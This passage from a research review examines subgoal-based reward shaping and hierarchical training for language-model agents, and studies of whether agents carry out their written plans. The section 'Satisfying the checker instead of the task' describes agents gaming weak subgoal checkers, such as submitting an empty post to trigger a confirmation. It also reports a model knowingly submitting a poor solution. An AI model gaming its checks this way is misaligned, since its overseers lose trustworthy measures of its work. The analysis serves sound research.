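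The gain is much less certain with Llama 3.1 8B. MiRA scored 41.2 per cent and WebRL 38.8, each with a standard error of more than 1 point. WebRL's developers reported 42.4 per cent for it in their own set-up.

Wang and colleagues also compare MiRA with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, none of which completed more than 23 per cent of the tasks. These models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how MiRA would perform against current web agents. MiRA's 43 per cent is also not especially high for a trained agent. The planner and executor that Erdogan and colleagues trained in 2025 reached 57.6 per cent on the same benchmark, although each of those models was almost six times as large as MiRA's.

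The March version also tested the subgoals without any training, by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of them to consult and update as it worked. This raised the model's success rate from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent, so the subgoals can evidently help as a plan as well as a source of reward.

### The missing guarantee

The two versions of the paper differ on whether MiRA's shaping can change the optimal policy. The March version says that the progress critic "does not bias the optimal policy" away from completing the task, because the outcome critic still learns only from final success. Elsewhere it acknowledges that practical methods, including its own, relax the assumptions behind that guarantee. The later version states that the guarantee does not apply to MiRA. The main results are the same in both versions.

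Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, MiRA leaves out the discount on the next state's potential. Suppose holding the cup raises the potential by 0.30. With MiRA's discount of 0.9, picking up the cup adds 0.30 to the return, and putting it down on the next turn subtracts only 0.27 after discounting. Each round trip therefore gains 0.03, where exact shaping would gain nothing. Second, the outcome critic predicts the return without the added rewards, but it serves as the baseline for returns that include them. The difference between the two is not a true advantage for either the original task or a shaped version of it.

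Progress labels also differ from exact shaping at the end of the episode, where they finish at 1 instead of returning to 0. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and then fails can keep up to 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.23, of reward that exact shaping would take back.

The loss of the guarantee may have practical effects. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the weight $\alpha$:

| Weight on progress | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
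|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With the milestone reward at its two highest weights, the agent did worse than with no milestone reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to pursue subgoal progress at the expense of the task. Exact potential-based shaping would have kept the same best policy at every weight, though a poor potential function can still make that policy harder to find.

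In this smaller experiment, keeping the outcome critic separate raised the success rate to 36.4 per cent, from 32.8 per cent with a single critic trained on the shaped returns.

### Other sources of the signal

MiRA relies on a language model to write the subgoals and to check them. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, do without subgoals altogether. AgentPRM is a process reward model, meaning a model that scores each step of a run. It learns from final results to predict the chance of success after each action, which Xi and colleagues call promise. It also learns to predict the change in that chance from one action to the next, which they call progress:

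$$\text{progress}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

AgentPRM credits a step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. This credit is the change in a potential, with the estimated chance of success as the potential. It is also an advantage if the environment is deterministic and gives no reward before the end. AgentPRM can therefore credit a step that looks like a detour. For example, an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment must first leave the page it wants to comment on.

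Xi and colleagues used AgentPRM mainly to guide a search. At each turn, the agent proposes several actions, and the search keeps the partial runs that AgentPRM scores highest. With a 3B model and the widest search, the agent completed 76.0 per cent of 100 WebShop tasks, compared with 54.5 per cent when using a scorer that learned promise but not progress. They also tried AgentPRM as a reward in reinforcement learning on two text-based games, where the agent improved faster and more steadily than with the other scorers.

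*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses a language model only once, before training. The model reads 50 example runs of TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and writes two short Python functions. One divides a run into subgoals, and the other checks the agent's inventory to determine whether the agent has reached a subgoal. For a birch trapdoor, the subgoals are to have one log, then six planks, then the trapdoor.

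A small executor receives a reward for reaching subgoals, with more reward per action for shorter routes. A small planner receives a reward only for the final item. Together, the two models have 11 million parameters and succeeded in 56 per cent of games, compared with 58 per cent when the researchers designed the subgoals by hand and 28 per cent for a version with no subgoals. The planner also learned to avoid subgoals that the executor could not complete. When the executor instead had to follow a fixed list of achievable subgoals, the success rate was 24 per cent.

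In SKILL-LR (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026, *Skill-Latent Rewards*), a language model writes the reward function for agents that move around small grids, collecting keys and opening doors. A vision-language model identifies the current subgoal from the image, and the reward function scores the agent's action against that subgoal. Another network then distributes credit across the turns according to how each one changes the predicted return.

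On a task with one key and one door, SKILL-LR learned faster than an agent given only the final reward. That agent eventually caught up and in some cases finished about 5 per cent ahead. A version that scored actions against the whole task instead of the current subgoal learned more slowly than SKILL-LR. These results come from three or four training runs per task. In the harder two-door task, some rival methods had numerical failures, so comparisons with their low scores do not fairly show how much subgoals help.

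| Method | Source of the subgoals | Source of the progress signal |
|---|---|---|
| MiRA | A language model, for each task | A critic trained on another model's checks of successful runs |
| AgentPRM | None | A model trained on final results |
| SCOPE | Code that a language model writes once | An exact check of the inventory |
| SKILL-LR | A language model, for each type of task | A reward function that a language model writes, and a return predictor |

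AgentPRM uses no subgoals, so it can't reward an agent for reaching a badly chosen one. But it has to learn which steps matter from final results, and it can't tell good steps from bad until some runs succeed. Correct subgoals provide that information in advance, but they help only if the agent can reach the first one. Wang and colleagues warn that on tasks where MiRA's agent can't do this, it has only the final reward to learn from.

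### Wrong subgoals and skipped milestones

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong subgoals by replacing item names in SCOPE's subgoals with others, while keeping the final goal the same. With a quarter of the names changed, the agent's success rate fell from 56 to 9 per cent, well below the 28 per cent it reached with no subgoals. With all of them changed, it fell to 2 per cent. Vague subgoals did much less harm. Removing the quantities, so that "six planks" became "planks", lowered success, but the agent still did better than with no subgoals.

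This test is harsher than most real mistakes, because the wrong names stayed in place throughout training and the executor depended on them. An agent like MiRA's, which never reads its subgoals and still gets the full reward for finishing, should be less vulnerable, although MiRA's results at high values of $\alpha$ suggest that it is not immune.

A correct list of subgoals can still exclude good solutions. One of MiRA's tasks is to like every post by a particular user in a forum, and the first two subgoals are to open the forum and search for the user's posts. A sample run in the paper instead starts from the user's profile and opens the list of their submissions. This route is sensible but may never meet the first subgoal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that successful agents sometimes take such routes, which partly explains the recall of 0.60. Mistakes by the checker may explain the remaining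 misses.

With exact shaping, a shortcut that works earns as much as the longer route, apart from discounting. With a plain bonus, the shortcut earns less, so an agent may learn to visit pages it doesn't need. MiRA falls between the two because its final reward is more than three times the most an agent can earn from progress.

### Satisfying the checker instead of the task

Even when a subgoal is sound, an agent may also learn to make it look complete if the check is too weak. For example, if a checker marks "submit the post" as complete whenever a confirmation message appears, an agent could earn the reward by submitting an empty post.

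The evidence for this in language-model agents is suggestive but indirect. After training with MiRA, the agent's rate of getting stuck fell from about 33 to 21 per cent, but its rate of stopping with an incorrect answer rose to about 31 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the model that judges final success, which often accepts a run that reaches the right page without verifying the answer. They saw the same tendency in all the agents they trained, including those without milestone rewards, so the subgoal checker is probably not the main cause.

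Xi and colleagues' search results show more directly how optimizing against a flawed scorer can backfire. They tested a 0.5B model on WebShop with a scorer trained to judge whole runs. When they widened the search from two partial runs with two continuations each to eight partial runs with eight continuations each, success fell from 19.5 to 8.0 per cent. A wider search finds more good runs, but also more bad ones that the scorer overrates. With AgentPRM as the scorer, the same widening raised success from 30.5 to 62.5 per cent, so the problem was the scorer and not the wider search.

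MiRA is partly protected against agents that fool the subgoal checker but fail the task, because its progress critic is trained only on runs that the outcome judge accepted. However, this leaves the critic with few examples of lost progress, since its labels only ever rise. It may fail to lower its prediction when an agent undoes a step, which is when shaping is supposed to take the reward back.

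SCOPE's inventory check is harder to fool because it tests whether the agent has specific items, such as six planks. Most subgoals on a website have no such test. People can find out whether an agent is gaming a checker by reviewing the checker's decisions before and after training to see whether it accepts more incomplete subgoals afterward. Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 examples by hand to test the program that classifies failures, but report no similar review of the subgoal checker.

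They suggest gradually reducing the milestone reward during training, so that by the end the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task. This would remove the incentive to satisfy the subgoal checker, but they have not tested it, and the agent's reward would still depend on the judge of final success.

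## Whether the gains come from the hierarchy

Agents with subgoals often score higher than agents without them, but that alone doesn't show that temporal abstraction helped, because the two agents usually differ in other ways. The agent with subgoals may explore more widely, write more text before acting, follow a more regular output format, learn from a stronger model's plans, or receive extra reward along the way. Any of these could also help a flat agent. In MiRA's training, for example, subgoals raised success only by adding to the reward.

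### The benefits claimed for a second level

Klissarov and colleagues divide the claimed benefits of temporal structure into better exploration, more accurate credit assignment, transfer to new tasks, longer-range planning and decisions that are easier for people to follow. Better exploration can have several causes. The agent may aim for subgoals that are easier to reach than the final goal, stick with one behavior for longer, or search among a few meaningful choices instead of a huge number of motor commands.

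Klissarov and colleagues weigh these benefits against a trade-off between final performance, experience and computation. Agents with options typically give up some performance to learn from less experience. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot from learning the movements, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on how long the agents train, since a two-level agent might lead after a thousand episodes but trail after a million.

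### Exploration in simulated robots

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested these benefits separately in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside, push a block to a target, or push a block to a target in a maze. In their best two-level agent, the upper level chose a new position for the robot to reach every ten steps, and the lower level moved its joints. This agent did well, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress in ten million steps.

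The ten-step interval affects both how long the robot pursues each position while gathering experience and how many steps each update of the upper level covers. When the researchers varied the two separately, any interval longer than one step was enough for the updates, and lengthening it further brought no consistent gain. For gathering experience, longer intervals tended to help on three of the four tasks, but an agent that chose a new position on every step could often still make progress that the flat agents couldn't.

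To separate exploration from learning, they then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the two-level one. The shadow chose joint movements directly, but 30 per cent of its training data came from the two-level agent's experience. If the upper level's choices made learning easier, the shadow should have performed worse. It did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided that its updates added up the rewards over several steps (three worked best) before relying on the critic. Flat agents that used multi-step rewards without the two-level agent's experience still failed, so the shadow's success depended on that experience.

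The last experiment removed the two-level agent altogether and gave flat agents similar ways to explore:

- In Explore & Exploit, one policy learned to do the task and another learned to reach randomly chosen positions. The program picked one of them to control the robot for a stretch of steps, then picked again.
- In Switching Ensemble, five policies all learned to do the task, and the program picked among them at random in the same way.

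Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the two-level agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at pushing an obstacle aside. Both methods usually worked better when one policy kept control for several steps, so temporally extended behavior was useful even without an upper level to choose it.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that the two-level agents succeeded mainly because they explored better. But the winning flat methods used several policies in separate networks, and performance dropped when the policies shared one network. Explore & Exploit also used the robot's position as its goal, which helps in a walking task. The researchers tested only fixed intervals and did not test transfer to new tasks, where reusable skills might matter more.

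Part of this result applies directly to language-model agents. PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ already combines rewards over many steps, so these agents don't need a second level for that. But the robot could observe everything relevant to its task, and a flat policy can always express the best behavior in that case. A language-model agent often can't see the whole situation, and its prompt may omit older observations. If it carries "clean the cup" from turn to turn, it also keeps a record that it has found the cup. A flat agent with a notes field could get the same benefit.

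### Applying the test to language-model agents

Paglieri and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the shadow test. Llama 3.3 70B played 1,024 games of Crafter, writing a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. The researchers then trained two copies of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these games, one on the plans and actions and the other on the same actions without the plans.

The copy that learned from the plans imitated better, and its training changed the original model less. After further training with PPO, it also learned from fewer games than the version without plans and reached difficult achievements more consistently. Unlike in the robot experiments, sharing the same experience did not eliminate the difference. This is probably because the teacher's plans explain its actions. Without them, a copy can't tell whether a teacher walking past a tree is looking for stone or has wandered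 off.

The plans also contain knowledge from a much larger model, and writing them gives the student extra text to work with before it acts. The amount of text can't fully explain the gains, since planning on every turn produced more text but worse results in tests of the untrained 70B model. Measuring how much the content matters would require comparing the plans with other text of the same length.

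HiPER's planner does not learn from a stronger model, so imported plans cannot explain its gains. But giving PPO the same output format closed about half of the gap between them on ALFWorld. The results Peng and colleagues report by task type make the remaining gain harder to interpret. On tasks with two objects, where separate credit for subgoals should help most, GiGPO with HiPER's format succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time and HiPER 91.3 per cent. HiPER's biggest lead over this version of GiGPO was on cooling an object, at 96.7 to 76.8 per cent, but GiGPO was slightly ahead on cleaning an object, which has just as many stages.

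These figures come from three runs of a small model, so the differences between task types may be noise. An agent trained with PPO and HiPER's prompt still writes a subgoal, keeps it and decides when to replace it, so the format's benefit may come partly from temporal abstraction. Unlike HiPER, PPO does not assign separate credit to those decisions.

Later results for HiPER raise the opposite doubt, that separate credit may help without much temporal abstraction. In ALFWorld runs with Qwen3 by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, HiPER outperformed GiGPO even though HiPER's segments were very short. Lengthening the segments with STAC improved performance further, but only by about a third as much. However, some of HiPER's switches may only have reworded the subgoal, in which case the same subgoal lasted longer than one segment.

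Extra attempts may also explain the gains. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary turn-by-turn agent that was given a plan with software that enforces the plan's structure, using the same models and tools. Enforcement raised success from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

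On ALFWorld, the best structure was a search in which the agent carries out several candidate plans separately and a judge picks the most promising run. Four independent attempts, each with a 48 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 93 per cent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, and the judge can choose wrongly, but repeated attempts could still account for much of the gain. On software repair, the best structure divided the task into subgoals for separate workers. The smaller gain there is better evidence that subgoals help, although each worker may also have benefited from a shorter prompt.

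A cleaner experiment would start from one model and give both agents the same training budget, with these controls:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Better exploration | Train the flat agent partly on the two-level agent's runs |
| Extra text | Let the flat agent write equally long text that describes the situation but sets no objective |
| Output format | Give the flat agent the same fields, with a note it can keep or rewrite in place of the subgoal |
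| Imported knowledge | Give both agents the same demonstrations and advice |
| Denser reward | Give both agents the same rewards and penalties |

The experiment could then vary how long subgoals last and whether training credits them separately, which makes four combinations. HiPER and PPO with HiPER's prompt come close to two of them, though HiPER also penalized keeping subgoals. The other two would use the same prompt but require a new subgoal on every turn.

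### Temporal abstraction without words

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built a second level that doesn't use language. Their base models are small networks that predict an agent's next action from what has happened so far, much as a language model predicts the next token. They trained these networks on recordings of expert agents visiting colored squares in a set order. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels.

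One environment was a seven-by-seven grid of squares with eight colors and four walls. In the other, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo had to walk to the squares by controlling eight joints. A subgoal was a pair of colors in the grid environment and a single color in the robot environment.

The researchers first examined the base model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and modifies. In the grid, a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from these numbers, although the model had learned only to predict one step at a time. They then learned a small adjustment for each subgoal, a matrix $U$ that changes the numbers $e$ at a middle layer:

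$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

For example, when the adjustment for "go to blue" is on, the model keeps choosing movements that lead to blue. The researchers could make the model complete longer sequences than any in its training data by switching the adjustments on in the right order.

This still required someone to label the subgoals and choose the order. To remove that requirement, the researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the residual stream and generates the adjustments itself. It turns a short code $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace with a new candidate $\tilde z_t$:

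$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

The model keeps the old code and continues with the same subgoal when $\beta_t$ is near 0, and switches to a new code when it is near 1. The metacontroller was trained to help the frozen base model predict the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry. During this stage it could read the whole recording, including later steps. $\beta_t$ settled close to 0 for long stretches and jumped to 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Training included no explicit penalty for switching, unlike the deliberation-cost method of Harb and colleagues.

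The result closely matches an option. The code identifies the option, the steered base model is its policy, and the switch is its termination condition. In the last stage, called internal RL, a new policy chooses the codes based only on what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning changes only this policy and treats the base model as part of the environment. Each code stays in force until the switch fires, so the policy makes one decision per subgoal instead of one per movement.

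The test tasks recombined familiar subgoals in new and longer sequences. In the grid, training sequences had three subgoals and the test sequence had six. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence, and one wrong color ended the episode. Ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO failed because the base model had only about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding by luck, so almost all attempts got the same score and gave it almost nothing to learn from. An agent that picked at random among the grid's four subgoals and carried each one out perfectly would complete the sequence about once in 4,096 attempts.

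Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while GRPO and the other methods failed to learn within a million episodes. The results cover 30 runs per method, far more than in most of the experiments on language-model agents.

To separate the effect of exploration from that of credit assignment, the researchers trained a version whose switch fired on every step, so each code lasted only one step. This version also began with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve. Good initial exploration was therefore not enough here, and the researchers attribute the difference to easier credit assignment when codes last longer. However, the switch fired on every step from the start of the metacontroller's training, so this version may also have learned worse codes.

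Freezing the base model was also necessary. When the base model trained together with the metacontroller, the switch usually fired only once, at the beginning, so one option covered the whole task, which is a well-known failure.

Temporal abstraction evidently doesn't have to be in words to be useful, though people can't read a code as they can read a subgoal written in words. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they designed the tasks around recombinable subgoals, which favors their method. They also didn't give the flat agent the kind of exploration that helped in Nachum and colleagues' experiments. The base models were small and had learned only navigation, so it isn't yet known whether the method works in large language models.

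### The case for flat training

If a model trained to predict single actions comes to represent subgoals internally, a separate planning level may be unnecessary. Studies cited by Kobayashi and colleagues also found planning inside a flat network trained by reinforcement learning to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and inside a language model writing rhymes. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tests planning methods on models without long reasoning, because models trained to reason at length already do part of the planning internally.

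Strong models can also work for a long time without having the task divided up for them. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications that had Claude Opus 4.5 work on one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the model still worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program. But he kept a separate planner that expanded a short request into a full specification, because without it the model built applications with fewer features. This evidence comes from a handful of runs.

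METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, made a more systematic comparison using time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR ran Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop and in Claude Code, which encourages to-do lists and can start subagents. When METR resampled the results to estimate uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7 per cent of the time, which is practically a tie. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. In one run, the model followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

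The evidence is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a ReAct loop with two structured designs that plan separately, using five models on questions that require web searches and reading files. Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design. But on the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most among them from the structured designs. Its scores with the best and worst designs differed by 28 points, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

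The 28-point figure leaves out runs that hit a software fault, which mostly affected the structured designs. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent had different tools, so the gap isn't purely an effect of planning. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, where a flat agent would normally do much of its planning. His result therefore shows that a written plan can help a strong model without extended reasoning, but not that it would help the same model with reasoning on.

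All these comparisons change the software around a finished model, so they can't show how best to train one. Anthropic and METR do not report whether these models' training gave separate credit to plans. A model that works well in a flat loop may have learned from structured tasks.

Peng and colleagues reply to the case for flat training by arguing that flat agents may plan in their reasoning, but "neither explicitly represent nor optimize for this structure". The work on internal controllers weakens the point about representation, at least for small models, because it found subgoals in the residual stream even though the models hadn't been explicitly trained to represent them. The same work supports the point about optimization, because GRPO failed to teach a model that already represented the right subgoals to combine them in a new order.

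That failure was extreme because the model almost never succeeded by chance. When some attempts succeed, flat training can make up for imprecise credit with more data, about eight times as much in the earlier cup example. A developer whose tasks run quickly in simulation may just run the extra episodes. Separate credit is more useful when each attempt takes hours, or when success is so rare that more attempts barely help.

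## Whether agents do what their plans say

An agent that writes "clean the cup" and then cleans it may be acting on the subgoal, or it may just be doing the obvious thing with a dirty cup. If the words have no effect on the actions, giving the subgoal its own credit can't improve them. An agent's behavior can fit its plan in three separate respects:

- Completion: the agent carried out the steps.
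- Order: it carried them out in the stated sequence.
- Causation: it acted as it did because of the plan, and a different plan would have led to different actions.

A transcript can show whether an agent completed the steps in its plan and in what order, but not whether the plan caused it to take them. Any agent that succeeds at the cup task has to find the cup, clean it and put it away in that order, whatever it wrote beforehand. To test whether the plan had an effect, researchers have to change the plan and keep everything else the same.

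A plan can also help an agent without controlling its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy decides. When people rated the written reasoning of a self-driving model, higher-rated reasoning did not consistently go with better driving.

### A score for compliance

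*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether agents complete the steps of a plan and follow them in order. It covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The agent is given this plan instead of writing it.

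A program labels each action with a phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the agreement was nearly perfect. Plan compliance then combines three scores. For a plan with $m$ phases, they are:

- phase compliance, the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run;
- order compliance, the size of the largest group of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by $m$;
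- phase fidelity, which is $m/(m+x)$ if the run also contains $x$ kinds of activity that are not in the plan.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{phase} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

The plan was to navigate, reproduce the bug, patch and validate. In one run, the agent first did these at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10, respectively. The longest rising sequence among these numbers, such as 1, 8, 10, has three members, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its overall score is $0.75^{1/3}$, or about 0.91, although it failed to fix the bug. In another failed run, the agent navigated, patched and submitted, scoring 1/2 for both phases and order, and 0.63 overall.

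Only first appearances count, so a glance at one file scores the same as a thorough search. A new test written before the patch counts as reproduction even if it doesn't reproduce the bug. Running the project's existing tests is good practice, but it lowers the score because it isn't in the standard plan. A run that does this and otherwise follows the plan perfectly has a fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of 0.93.

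Of the four models Liu and colleagues tested, Devstral-small followed the plan's phases and their order most consistently, and DeepSeek-R1 least. DeepSeek-V3 almost never acted outside the plan but often skipped phases. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference.

GPT-5 mini followed its plan slightly less when it succeeded, though this could be chance. On easy problems, where the bug report often contains enough detail to locate the fault, it tended to skip reproducing the bug and go straight to the patch. On harder problems it followed the plan more closely. Departing from the plan was probably a sensible shortcut in many of these runs, so a low compliance score doesn't always indicate failure.

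### Eight versions of one plan

Liu and colleagues also changed the plan itself. They ran every version on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan | Main effect on success |
|---|---|
| Standard | The baseline |
| None | Lower for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Without reproduction | Lower for all four models |
| Without validation | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
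| With existing tests run at the start and end | Lower for DeepSeek-V3, slightly lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| With a summary of changes at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| With the patch before reproduction | Moderately lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard, repeated every five turns | Higher for all four models |

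Without a plan, the agents followed workflows they had apparently learned in training. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. A high compliance score under the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the instruction.

The reordered plan, which puts patching before reproducing the bug, helps show whether an agent is following the plan or its own habits. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. Its order compliance in successful runs averaged 0.75, the same score that a run following the old order would get against the new plan.

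The instructions still had some effect. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often and fixed fewer of them than they did with no plan. A partial plan can evidently stop an agent from taking a useful step it would otherwise take. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan.

DeepSeek-R1's results are poor evidence for that conclusion. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 runs, so the program couldn't execute them. It did the same in 413 runs when the only change to the plan was an added summary at the end. These failures show that the model is sensitive to its prompt, but they show little about the value of the reproduction phase.

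Without a plan, each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems that it had failed with the standard plan. Between 4 and 16 of these were problems that the model had failed in all three runs with the standard plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep revising its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though they warn that the model may have seen the fix in training.

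The reminders raised success for every model but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so better compliance can't fully explain the gains. A reminder may also bring the agent back to the repair when it has started looking through unrelated folders.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13 per cent lower on average. This comparison used only 31 problems, each of which at least one model could solve.

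### Plans the agent writes for itself

Oota and colleagues studied plans that agents write for their own tasks. In the unenforced version, the plan stays in the prompt while the model acts turn by turn, but the program doesn't make it follow the steps.

A checking program drops any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to an action in the run with the same purpose and object. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches occur in the plan's order, though other actions can come between them. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, including runs on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on many websites.

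| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
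| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

On ALFWorld, the agents kept the order in 22 to 27 per cent of runs, and in almost none when the plan had eight or more steps. The rate falls with length partly because a plan counts as kept only if the agent keeps every step. An agent that keeps each step 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would keep a whole five-step plan 33 per cent of the time and a nine-step plan 13 per cent. DeepSeek-V4's drop from 37 to 21 per cent is about what a constant rate per step would give. Gemma 4's drop from 50 to 5 per cent is much steeper, so something else must contribute. Long plans probably go with harder tasks, and each run was limited to 24 actions.

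The rule also treats sensible changes as violations. An agent that plans to look for the cup on the countertop and then go to the sink fails the check if it sees the cup in the sink on the way and never goes to the countertop. An agent that lists two alternative places to look may also fail if it finds the cup in the first and skips the second.

Conversely, an action can match a step without achieving anything, because the rule doesn't check whether the action worked. An agent that tries to clean the cup and gets an error message has still matched "clean the cup". *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for robots, which compares the written plan with the physical outcome of their movements.

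Even people find it difficult to judge whether a run followed its plan. Two annotators read the same 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The checking program agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The labels that Liu and colleagues used are far more reliable because classifying one action is easier than deciding whether a whole run followed a loosely worded plan. The exact percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that agents often fail to carry out unenforced plans.

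### Making the program enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four executors that enforce a plan's structure. The fixed executor runs the steps as written. The sequential executor runs a step, looks at the result and may revise the remaining steps. The hierarchical executor assigns subgoals to workers, and the search executor tries several plans and has a judge pick the best run. The table shows success rates in per cent. "Best" is the highest-scoring of the four executors for that model and benchmark.

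| Benchmark and model | No plan | Unenforced plan | Fixed | Best | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 41.5 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
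| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 25.7 |

The gains from enforcement given earlier compare DeepSeek-V4's results without enforcement to those with its best executor, so they do not measure the benefit of simply following the plan. The fixed executor comes closest to simply following the plan, and with it DeepSeek-V4 gained only 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 on SWE-bench. Gemma 4 gained much more with the fixed executor, but had done very badly on ALFWorld without enforcement.

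The search executor makes about three attempts per task. To test whether repetition alone explains its lead on ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4 three times on each task without a plan. At least one run succeeded on 60 per cent of the tasks, so even always picking the best run would have fallen far short of the search executor's 92 per cent. Trying different plans probably makes the attempts more varied. For Qwen3.6, however, three runs without a plan reached 76 per cent, close to the search executor's 80, so repetition could account for most of that gain.

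Enforcing the order doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan either. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans had 13.7 steps on average, of which the agent completed about two before it ran out of turns. It completed the whole plan in 0.5 per cent of tasks. Yet DeepSeek-V4 fixed 44 per cent of the bugs with this executor, more than with any other, so many of the planned steps must have been unnecessary.

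### Why models choose planning modes poorly

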